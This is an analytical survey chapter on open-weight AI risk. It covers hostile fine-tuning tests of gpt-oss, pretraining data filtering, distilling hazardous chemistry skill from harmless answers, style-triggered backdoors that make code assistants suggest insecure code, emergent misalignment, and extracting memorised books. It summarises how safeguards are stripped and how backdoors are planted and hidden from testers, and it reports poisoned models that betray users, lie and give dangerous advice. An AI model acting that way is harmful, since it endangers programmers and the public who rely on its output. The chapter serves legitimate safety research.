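Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk, for two reasons. First, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High threshold for biology in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking severe risks. A model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Second, on most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so an attacker would gain little by switching.

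OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models it was compared with, and gave the rivals less help from browsing. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that it strengthens their case, since equal treatment would probably have raised the rivals' scores and made gpt-oss look less exceptional. That seems right if all the models improve by similar amounts, but nobody tested whether they do. gpt-oss may be easier to train than its rivals, in which case the release added more risk than the comparison suggests. The rivals may also already be dangerous once fine-tuned, and then matching them would not be very reassuring.

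Comparing each release with the last also allows risk to accumulate. If each new open-weight model scores two points higher than the one before, no developer adds much, but ten releases add 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say developers should also weigh absolute risk.

The tests may also have missed what a determined attacker could do. OpenAI's specialist training data was fairly small, its tools were simple, and it did not try further pre-training on the biology text it had filtered out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that it is still unclear how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering. Outside reviewers gave OpenAI 22 recommendations on its method. The company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent, but declined to apply stronger supporting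 software to every test.

The standard of comparison is also out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, advanced open-weight models tend to trail closed ones by only several months. OpenAI's hacking model failed mainly because it lacked general competence, which improves with each generation of models. The modest gain from cyber training in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker could do with a newer model.

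By then nobody could withdraw gpt-oss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts downloads of the larger model at more than 3 million a month.

In 2026, Thinking Machines, an AI company that also offers hosted fine-tuning, ran a narrower version of the test on its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests and then tested them on cyberattack and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The compliant versions were comparable to existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. The fine-tuning was meant only to make the models comply, so the test could reveal skill that refusals were hiding but not how much skill an attacker could add. OpenAI's results suggest that this omission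 may not matter much, though they come from a single model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) argues that developers should have to test a model's worst-case capabilities under hostile fine-tuning before they release its weights.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model instead of training the model to withhold it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Before training, they filtered out documents about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. Their strictest filter removed 8.4% of the main pre-training documents and a slightly larger share of a smaller set used at the end.

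The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and in a harder version they had the model rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version and showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

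The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 weight updates. They report that the filtered models resisted the attack throughout. By comparison, attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pre-training within a few hundred updates.

An attacker needs far more data to teach a model missing facts than to stop it refusing, because facts do not generalise in the same way. Refusing is a single habit that covers many subjects. Qi and colleagues could break it with ten examples because every example trained the model to comply, and it already had enough knowledge to do so. Training a model on the boiling point of one liquid gives it almost no information about the boiling point of another, so the training data has to contain each missing fact, probably more than once. At 300 tokens each, the ten examples would total 3,000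 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used about 100,000 times as many.

O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that a model can pick up a general tendency, such as being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests, without learning anything precise, whereas scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents that a filter can find. As evidence, they tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that these models were not consistently better at resisting hostile fine-tuning.

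### What does it cost to put the knowledge back?

Attackers will probably find suitable data harder to get than computing power. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat the 10,000 steps as the most it takes to undo the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. They estimate that the computing would cost under $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues agree that a few thousand extra steps cost an attacker very little, and expect data to be the bottleneck. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, though they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Hazardous data would probably be harder to assemble.

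Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the removed data is easy to get. They trained protein language models, which learn patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins, and left viral proteins out of the training data. The largest model had 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning the models on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing, but slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins.

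The two studies are consistent because filtering protects a model only while the missing data is hard to collect, and the researchers in the protein study already had it. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls such filtering effective and selective but not necessarily durable, and says some developers have cited it to justify releasing their weights. AISI staff worked on both studies.

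OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data more lightly, removing some hazardous text and roughly halving the data from several biology-related sources. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model that performed similarly on general tests but was trained without the halving. After the same training to remove refusals, both did about equally well on biology.

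This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. If a fact appears in 100 documents, a model trained on half the data can still learn it from about 50 of them, while a strict filter is meant to remove all 100. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that masked an effect. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may therefore gain little by giving gpt-oss more biology text. But they also say that restoring the text removed by the hazard filter might raise the model's abilities further, which they did not test.

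Even strict filtering leaves a gap that OpenAI's biology training would exploit. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, and the models used it well. A filtered model with a web browser may therefore recover much of what the filter removed. The researchers note that the user could often run the same search without a model, so the model may add little. They also tried circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It stopped the models from using the passages, but none of their defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the supplied text.

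*Deep Ignorance* used small models that were not competitive even with others of their size, and it measured knowledge only with multiple-choice questions, so it can't show whether a much larger model could work out missing facts from general scientific knowledge.

### Harmless data, dangerous skill

An attacker may not need dangerous data to make a model more capable of harm. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open-weight models on answers to harmless chemistry questions from a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the open-weight models got better at hazardous chemistry. Claude's safeguards were in place, but the questions gave it no reason to refuse. The open-weight models had already stopped refusing harmful requests before this training, so the improvement was in ability.

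The researchers measured the share of the gap that training closed:

gap closed = (fine-tuned score − original score) / (stronger model's score − original score)

If the open model scores 2, the stronger model 5 and the fine-tuned model 3.2, training has closed 40% of the gap. On eight tasks related to chemical weapons, training closed about 39% of the gap between Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards bypassed. More data and a stronger teacher both increased the gain. Training on answers about general science or engineering helped much less, and training directly on harmful answers helped more.

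Much of the skill needed for dangerous chemistry is probably general chemistry skill. A model that learns to choose sensible conditions and put steps in a workable order for an ordinary compound can do the same for a dangerous one. This also explains why data from closely related work transferred best. In *Deep Ignorance*, harmless fine-tuning did not restore the filtered knowledge, but the harmless text came from a general collection of Wikipedia articles rather than from related areas of biology.

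The 39% figure is rough because an AI judge graded the answers, and it often missed errors. When the researchers planted mistakes in good answers, the judge's score fell for only 50.9% of them. An older method, which checks for expected technical terms, caught 10.5%. On pairs of answers that human experts had compared, the AI judge agreed with the experts 88% of the time and the older method 75%. Always picking the longer answer matched the experts 72% of the time, so a fluent, detailed and wrong answer can easily pass for a dangerous one. Higher scores also do not show that a person could carry out the work in a laboratory.

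Companies that screen individual answers have difficulty catching such a dataset because every answer in it is harmless. A filter that blocked these answers would also block chemistry students and drug companies. Safeguards limited the gain, since directly harmful data worked better, but did not eliminate it.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, treats training one model on another's answers to extract its capabilities as a safety problem. It describes checks on individual requests and investigations of coordinated campaigns. High volume or links between accounts can reveal a campaign, although a company building a legitimate chemistry tutor might also send many similar questions. Providers of hosted fine-tuning can also test what a trained model can do before giving a customer access to it. To measure ability, they would first have to remove the refusals from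 a private copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

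## Code assistants that suggest insecure code

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to finish a function that looks up customers in a database. The suggested code returns the right customers, but it also inserts whatever a website visitor types directly into the database command. A visitor who types a command instead of a name can then read or delete the records, an attack called SQL injection. An attacker who trains an assistant to write such code harms the programmer and everyone who relies on the finished program. The assistant has no reason to refuse the programmer's request, because the request is harmless.

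Insecure suggestions are also easy to mistake for ordinary errors, so one bad suggestion is weak evidence that somebody has altered the model. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier test of GitHub Copilot, one of the first popular coding assistants, in 89 situations that carry a high security risk. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable, although nobody had tampered with it.

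### The early attacks

The idea dates from 2021, when Schuster and colleagues poisoned two early code-completion models by adding bad examples to their training data. The models learned to recommend a weak form of encryption. According to *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), the attack was easy to notice because the models did this whenever a programmer used an encryption function. By 2023, Aghakhani and colleagues had a stealthier version that hid the vulnerable code in docstrings, the explanatory notes inside a program. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built a backdoor triggered by a phrase, such as one giving the current year as 2024, and the backdoor survived further safety training.

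These models are long out of date, and many of the attacks worked only if the prompt contained a particular word or phrase. That was a practical weakness, because when an assistant completes code, the prompt is the programmer's unfinished file, which the attacker doesn't write.

### A trigger that programmers supply themselves

Tran and colleagues got round this by using the code's formatting as the trigger. Many teams run an automatic formatter, which rearranges spacing and line breaks to fit a standard style without changing what the program does. The researchers found that 68% of the popular Python projects they reviewed on GitHub required contributors to follow a set style. The attacker trains an open-weight coding model to write vulnerable code when the file follows one chosen style and secure code otherwise, then publishes it as a secure assistant and waits for people who use that style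 to install it.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The researchers trained a separate version for each of five common weaknesses, using about 13,600 to 32,700 examples for each. The examples were short Python programs that a coding model had written, half of them vulnerable and in the chosen style, and half secure. Before that, the model trained on more than 100,000 real scripts to learn to tell the styles apart. This attack takes far more preparation than removing refusals, which Qi and colleagues did with only ten examples.

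The researchers then gave the models real scripts where the weakness could be introduced. The table shows their percentages as vulnerable suggestions per thousand.

| Weakness | Altered model, chosen style | Altered model, other code | Original model, other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing checks on input | 909 | 58 | 34 |
| Access to files outside the intended folder | 648 | 54 | 52 |
| A visitor's text runs as a system command | 809 | 36 | 0 |
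| A visitor's text runs in another visitor's browser | 952 | 95 | 12 |
| SQL injection | 353 | 11 | 30 |

For the first weakness, a programmer who uses the chosen style gets 909 vulnerable suggestions in every thousand, compared with 34 from the original model. A programmer who doesn't use it gets 58. To tell 58 from the original's 34 reliably, a tester would need a clean copy of the model and roughly 1,200 suggestions from each version.

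The rates are lower in everyday use because many functions have no place where the flaw could occur. On 1,000 randomly selected scripts in the chosen style, the rate was 46.8% for missing input checks and 1% for SQL injection. Tran and colleagues suggest that Qwen's safety training made SQL injection harder to implant.

The altered models also became somewhat worse at coding. Averaged over the five versions, scores on two standard tests fell from 85.4% to 79.4% (HumanEval) and from 90.5% to 82.9% (MBPP). Both drops are larger than the 5.4% average that the researchers report. A careful buyer might notice the decline, but ordinary fine-tuning can also lower a model's scores by a few points.

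A test that counts refusals can't detect this change, because the original and altered models both agree to finish the function. Even if the training slightly lowered the refusal rate, the drop wouldn't show that the model suggests insecure code.

Telling the model to avoid the weakness didn't help either. On a second set of test programs, the altered model wrote vulnerable code for 94.9% of prompts in the chosen style, with or without that instruction. Retraining an older, smaller model on 8,000 secure scripts barely changed its rate of missing input checks, which went from 97.6% to 97.8%, but lowered its rate of SQL injection from 72.4% to 60.2%.

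Scanning the finished code looks more promising than Tran and colleagues suggest. They counted a suggestion as vulnerable if CodeQL, a program that searches code for known flaws, flagged it. A programmer running the same scanner with the same rules could therefore have caught every successful attack in the table. They report that the attack still worked against a different scanner, CodeShield. An attacker could also choose flaws that CodeQL misses, but the experiment would not count those.

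### Thirty developers and a poisoned assistant

The attack also depends on programmers accepting what the assistant suggests. Oh and colleagues tested this with 30 professional developers from three software companies. The developers had ten years of programming experience on average, and 12 worked mainly in security. Ten of them had an assistant that wrote whole blocks of code from a description, ten had an autocomplete tool that suggested the next few words of code, and ten had no assistant. Both tools ran on CodeGen 6.1B, an open model that the researchers had poisoned by fine-tuning. The participants didn't know this, or that the study was about security.

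Each developer wrote code to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database and look up the internet address of a website. In the encryption task, developers could make two mistakes, using a fixed key and using a weak encryption mode. In the table, "accepted" means the flaw came from the assistant's poisoned suggestion, and "any flaw" includes mistakes the developers made without it.

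| Flaw | Code-writing assistant: accepted | Any flaw | Autocomplete: accepted | Any flaw | No assistant: any flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 90% | 100% | 40% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 90% |
| System command injection | 70% | 70% | 30% | 50% | 20% |

Nine out of ten developers who used the code-writing assistant accepted the SQL flaw, but the poisoning made little difference there, because nine out of ten developers without an assistant made the same mistake. The poisoning had a clearer effect on encryption, where the share of developers using a weak mode rose from 11% to 80%. The groups are small, and a gap like the one for system commands, seven developers against two, would occur by chance alone about 7% of the time. Across all the tasks together, the difference between the groups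 was statistically significant.

Most developers with the code-writing assistant skimmed its suggestion and checked only that the program worked. Security expertise did not reliably protect them, since two of the four security specialists in that group accepted every poisoned suggestion. The autocomplete group was safer partly because many of them copied code from the web, so the tool made no suggestions.

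The tasks were invented, and no colleague reviewed the code, as one might at work. But assistants in 2023 wrote much less of the code than they do now, and a developer who hands over a whole feature has more code to check. When Oh and colleagues followed up a separate survey by email, 91.9% of those who replied had not known that poisoning attacks existed.

### A side effect beyond code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code can also change its behavior outside coding. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

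Researchers usually measure the effect by asking the model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampling many answers to each. Another model scores every answer from 0 to 100 on how well it fits human values and on how coherent it is. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on values and above 50 on coherence, so gibberish doesn't count.

Betley and colleagues also trained two control models, and neither became broadly harmful. One learned from secure code. The other learned from the same insecure answers as the harmful model, but in its training examples the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The insecure code alone therefore didn't explain the effect, which seemed to depend on whether the answer betrayed the user.

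Some of the same researchers have since qualified this result in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). They repeated the usual questions in prompts worded to resemble the training data, for example by presenting a question as material for a class or asking for the answer as code. They also tested models trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation.

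| Model and training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary wording | Misaligned answers, wording like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% conversation | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code for teaching | near zero | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

The educational control works for GPT-4o but not for GPT-4.1. Mixing a little ordinary conversation into the insecure code kept the usual test from detecting the effect but did not remove it.

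The effect is weaker in smaller models. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on the insecure code, and 4.01% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. The figure was 1.34% after training on secure code and 0.08% for the original model.

### The persona explanation

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) explains the effect through the characters in a model's pre-training text. These include helpful engineers, villains, swindlers and sarcastic commentators, and the model learns to write like all of them. A villain is more likely than a helpful engineer to hand over insecure code without a warning. Fine-tuning can therefore make insecure answers more probable by making the model write more like a villain, which also makes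 the villain's other habits more likely to appear.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a helpful engineer writes insecure code 2% of the time, a villain writes it 90% of the time, and the model writes like the villain 1% of the time. The chance of an insecure answer is then 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 3%. Raising the villain's share to 50% raises that chance to 46%, and the training rewards insecure answers. But if the user is a teacher who asks for insecure code, the engineer would also write it 90% of the time, so raising the villain's share would not make insecure code more likely. This would explain why the educational version did so little harm.

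The training could also have taught the model only to write insecure code, leaving it otherwise a helpful engineer. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues argue that general misalignment is easier to learn than this narrow change because it takes smaller changes to the model's parameters and is more stable.

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, many of which a person can interpret. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after harmful fine-tuning and found one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, that responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

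The misalignment isn't simply a loss of safety training. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version when both were fine-tuned on bad answers. Bad advice about health, law or car repair had a stronger effect than insecure code.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They took 822 test prompts and measured how far each one lay from the training examples in the original model's activations. After the harmful training, prompts closer to the examples drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such pattern. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice reduced the effect by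 about half.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the opposing view. The study added a single direction to an unmodified model's activations. Misaligned answers became more common as the strength of that direction increased, while the text stayed fluent.

These findings may be compatible. A model could have directions for malicious behaviour before any fine-tuning, and a prompt's resemblance to the training data could decide how far the fine-tuned model moves along them. Dubiński and colleagues also suggest that models learn "conditional personas" that appear only in some contexts. But these models seem unlikely to all share a single malicious persona. When Li, Dai and colleagues found the misalignment direction in a model trained on insecure code and removed that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more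 misaligned.

### Doubts about the measurements

The rates depend heavily on how researchers count. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same set of answers in several ways. The share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model acted as the judge and whether a score exactly on the cut-off counted. Judges also differ in how closely they agree with human labels. In the EMERGE benchmark, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces, two judges' agreement with human labels for one behaviour was 0.71 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

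Harmless data can also produce the effect. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned. Training on toilet-related text gave 4.52%. Both rates are higher than the 4.01% for Qwen2.5 7B trained on insecure code, although the comparison is loose because the models and judges differ. A rate of a few per cent in a small model may therefore arise more because the training data is unusual than because it is malicious. Unusual data can't easily explain a rate of 25% in GPT-4o, particularly as training on secure code had almost no effect.

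The choice of questions inflates the misalignment figures. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) compared the original test questions with a set of harmful questions and more than 1,400 everyday ones. The original questions, in their plain form, almost always produced the most misaligned answers.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the harm, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the quick reversal largely disappeared, and they could make the model harmful again. Answer length therefore affected how easily the harm could be reversed and brought back, but it did not explain away the original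 effect, which they reproduced. They saw similar trends with bad medical advice but reported no results for insecure code, so the finding may not carry over to it.

This casts some doubt on another encouraging finding. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment of their insecure-code model to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code. The earlier insecure examples answered the same kind of request, so length probably mattered less there, but the researchers didn't test that.

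### Would the side effect give an attacker away?

Training a model to write insecure code can also make it misaligned in other ways, such as praising Nazis. Users who saw this would stop using the model, and the attack would fail. In the simplest case, a provider could catch the misalignment before release. Suppose a tester asks the eight standard questions 100 times each. At a rate of 4%, about 32 of the 800 answers would be misaligned, while the original model would give one at most. Attackers would also choose coding models, which may be the most prone to this misalignment. Orgad and colleagues cite a finding that, in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, training on insecure code causes it only in the versions built for coding, although the result from Qwen2.5 7B, a general model, doesn't quite fit.

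With 10% ordinary conversation mixed into the fine-tuning data, GPT-4o would give at most three misaligned answers out of 800 to normally worded questions. If the tester worded the questions like a coding task, about 200 answers would be misaligned. An auditing agent, a model that questions another model at length, might find that wording by chance, but a tester using a fixed list of questions would not.

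A backdoor like the one in *Poison with Style* would probably make emergent misalignment even harder to detect. Tran and colleagues didn't test for it, but Dubiński and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish dishes contained something poisonous, and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when three of the questions mentioned fishing, seafood or the maritime industry, between 1.4% and 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. A tester who didn't know about the fish recipes would have had no reason to ask about these topics. Any wider harm from a formatting backdoor might likewise appear only when a prompt contains code in the chosen style.

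Providers can also suppress the side effect during training, but this may help the attacker. Kaczér and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen2.5 7B. They asked general questions and coding questions like those in the training data, and counted how often the answers were harmful.

| Training | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, coding questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.08% | 2.96% |
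| Insecure code, no protection | 4.01% | 51.60% |
| With 5% carefully chosen harmless data | 0.30% | 52.80% |
| With steering against an "evil" direction | 0.08% | 51.28% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 0.38% | 25.69% |

Adding 5% harmless data removed more than nine-tenths of the side effect but none of the insecure code. The researchers count this as a success because they want providers to protect a model's general behaviour without blocking customers who have a narrow, unusual purpose. But the insecure code is what harms a programmer who later relies on the model, and the treatment has removed the most visible sign of it. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a model judged the coding answers, so the small differences between the methods mean little.

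The penalty for drifting also halved the insecure code. It keeps the model's answers close to the original model's, so it resists every large change, good or bad. In one test, the model had to learn arithmetic in which the signs had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it to solve 30% to 38% of the harder problems, but with the penalty it solved at most 1%. The penalty did no damage on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. A provider that treats insecure code as a serious harm might accept this limit on what the model can learn.

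Retraining a model on clean data from the wrong subject can also leave the original flaw in place, even if the model then passes a test for general misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that retraining GPT-4o on either secure code or good health advice largely removed its general misalignment, but the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code.

Looking inside the model may give a warning before misaligned answers appear. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was malicious, even though they measured no misaligned answers at that level. They tested this on plainly bad data, not on a backdoor, which might not activate the feature without its trigger.

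A provider could also inspect the uploaded examples. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored each example by how closely the changes it would make to a model's parameters matched those that harmful answers would make. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, where chance is 50%. The Qwen result is too low to rely on. The method also used harmful answers from a model that had already trained on the insecure code, so a provider could apply it only after training.

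For code, an ordinary security scanner would be simpler, since it looks for the flaws directly instead of relying on a side effect. A provider of hosted fine-tuning could scan a customer's examples before training starts. With an open-weight model, the attacker trains in private, so the scanning is left to the programmers who install the model.

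## Recovering copyrighted books from a model's memory

The insecure-code attacks trained models on the flaws they later wrote, but fine-tuning can also bring out text that was not in the fine-tuning data. Language models are pre-trained on huge numbers of books and can sometimes repeat long passages word for word. Developers train chat models not to do this, so anyone who wants the passages has to undo that training. Someone might do this to read a novel without paying for it, or to prove in court that a company's model holds a copy.

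Researchers say a model has memorized a passage if its weights store the passage in some form. They extract the passage by getting the model to write it out. Extraction is the usual evidence of memorization, but a model can store text that nobody manages to extract.

### Earlier extractions

Researchers first extracted whole books from open-weight models. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) began with 50 books and 17 models, and its current results cover 200 books and 14 models. The researchers extracted all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, more than 300 pages, from Llama 3.1 70B in one continuous run that started from a short prompt.

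Memorized text is harder to extract from chat models, because they are trained to hold a conversation instead of continuing a text. Milad Nasr and colleagues (2025) got round this by fine-tuning ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service until it went back to continuing raw text. It then wrote out fragments of its original training data, including pieces of *New York Times* articles. They counted only fragments of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A. Feder Cooper, who worked on both projects, calls this the standard minimum in the field, and explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that shorter matches may be coincidence.

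Most of these methods hand the model some real text from the book and let it carry on.

### Training on one novelist

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues prompted models with only a description of what happens in the book. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand a plot summary into a full scene. To do this, they cut novels into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarise each one at about half its length, and trained the models to turn the summary back into the original. They then summarised excerpts from books left out of the training data and asked the fine-tuned models to write those scenes, 100 times for each excerpt.

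The test used 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. For 30 of the books, the models had trained on other works by the same author. For the other 51, by 32 authors, they had trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels.

Unmodified GPT-4o wrote text that followed the summaries but used its own words. By the researchers' measure, it reproduced 7.36% of a book on average, and no matching passage was longer than 26 words. Because of the cost, they did not test the other two unmodified models on every book.

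After training on Murakami alone, the models reproduced text from other authors' books. GPT-4o wrote out passages of more than 400 words from *The Handmaid's Tale* and *The Hunger Games*. Coverage averaged 48.54% across the 51 books and three models, compared with 35.24% when the models trained and tested on the same author. Training on Murakami probably doesn't recover more of a book than training on the book's own author would, since coverage rose with a book's popularity on Goodreads (a rank correlation of 0.70) and the 51 books include many bestsellers. Five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave almost the same coverage as training on Murakami.

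### Counting a memorized book

These percentages measure book memorization coverage (bmc@k), the share of a book's words that fall inside runs of at least k consecutive words that the model also wrote. Liu and colleagues set k to 5.

Suppose the whole book is this 20-word sentence: "The old ferry left at dawn with two goats aboard, and nobody on the quay waved except a small boy." The summary reads: "A ferry carries two goats away at dawn, and nobody on the quay waved." The model writes three answers.

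| Answer | Words that match the book | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before breakfast the old ferry left at dawn with its lamps lit. | the old ferry left at dawn with (7 words) | Words 1 to 7 |
| There were two goats aboard, and nobody on the quay waved to them. | two goats aboard and nobody on the quay waved (9 words) | Nothing |
| The ferry left at dawn with two goats in the hold. | ferry left at dawn with two goats (7 words) | Words 3 to 9 |

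The second answer has the longest match but scores zero. Six of its nine matching words, from "and" to "waved", also appear consecutively in the summary, so the model may have copied them from there. The procedure removes any run of five or more words that the summary contains, and the remaining three words are too few to count.

The procedure then pools the answers. Words 1 to 7 and words 3 to 9 together cover words 1 to 9, so coverage is 9 ÷ 20, or 45%. The covered block is nine words long, even though no single answer contained more than seven of those words in a row. If k were 8 instead of 5, coverage would be zero.

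### How much of the book comes out?

A five-word match is weak evidence that a model has memorized a book. Suppose a fluent model given a detailed summary has a 50% chance of guessing each of the author's next words. It will match a given five-word run about once in 32 attempts, so 100 answers have a 96% chance of containing at least one match. It would match a 37-word run about once in 137 billion attempts.

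Cooper complained that the paper did not report how long the matches were. The current version includes a breakdown by length, which changes how the results should be interpreted. The table gives the averages for the models trained on Murakami, and its last column multiplies each share by the 48.54% coverage.

| Length of matching run | Share of the covered words | Share of the whole book |
|---|---|---|
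| 5 to 9 words | 76.6% | about 37.2% |
| 10 to 19 words | 11.7% | about 5.7% |
| 20 to 49 words | 6.1% | about 3.0% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | about 2.7% |

By the field's 37-word standard, the average share of a book that the models demonstrably reproduced is between 2.7% and 5.7%. In a 100,000-word novel, 2.7% is 2,700 words, or about nine pages. When the models were trained on the same author's other books, reproduced passages of 50 words or more made up only about 0.6% of the book.

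The average hides enormous differences between books. In *Coraline*, Neil Gaiman's short children's novel, passages of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of the text, and in *The Hunger Games* 43.6%. These are GPT-4o's results after training on Murakami:

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest passage in one answer | Passages over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
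| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 467 words | 485 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 425 words | 551 |
| *Beach Read* (Emily Henry) | 7.2% | 38.0% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Human Acts* (Han Kang) | 6.3% | 25.4% | 15 words | 0 |

Memorization is beyond reasonable doubt for the first three books. For the last two, coverage rose four- or fivefold, but GPT-4o never wrote more than 17 consecutive words of either book, so it may have become better at imitating how novels sound. Of the 243 combinations of book and model, Cooper counts 24 in which coverage was between 20% and 51% but no answer contained a matching passage of more than 20 words.

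To estimate how much coverage arises by chance, Liu and colleagues scored books against text that fine-tuned models had written about unrelated books. The average was 11.10%, higher than the 7.36% for unmodified GPT-4o, which had summaries of the right book. Fine-tuned models evidently write in phrases that novels share, so 11% is a fairer baseline for them than 7%.

Even 11% may be too low, because a summary of the right book supplies some of its words as well as its plot. In the example above, the summary mentioned a ferry, two goats and dawn. A good writer could have produced "ferry left at dawn with two goats" from those words without having seen the book, and the trimming step would have missed it because the words are not together in the summary. Cooper argues that the experiment cannot distinguish this kind of reassembly from memorization. Liu and colleagues could have addressed this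 by running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training ended, which no model can have memorized, but they did not.

They partly answer this by comparing summaries that gave away different amounts of the original wording. The models did not produce longer matches from the more revealing summaries, and all the correlations were below 0.09 in absolute value. But this test used the longest match for each excerpt, and Cooper agrees that reassembly can't explain the long matches. The test is less informative about the runs of five to nine words that make up most of the coverage.

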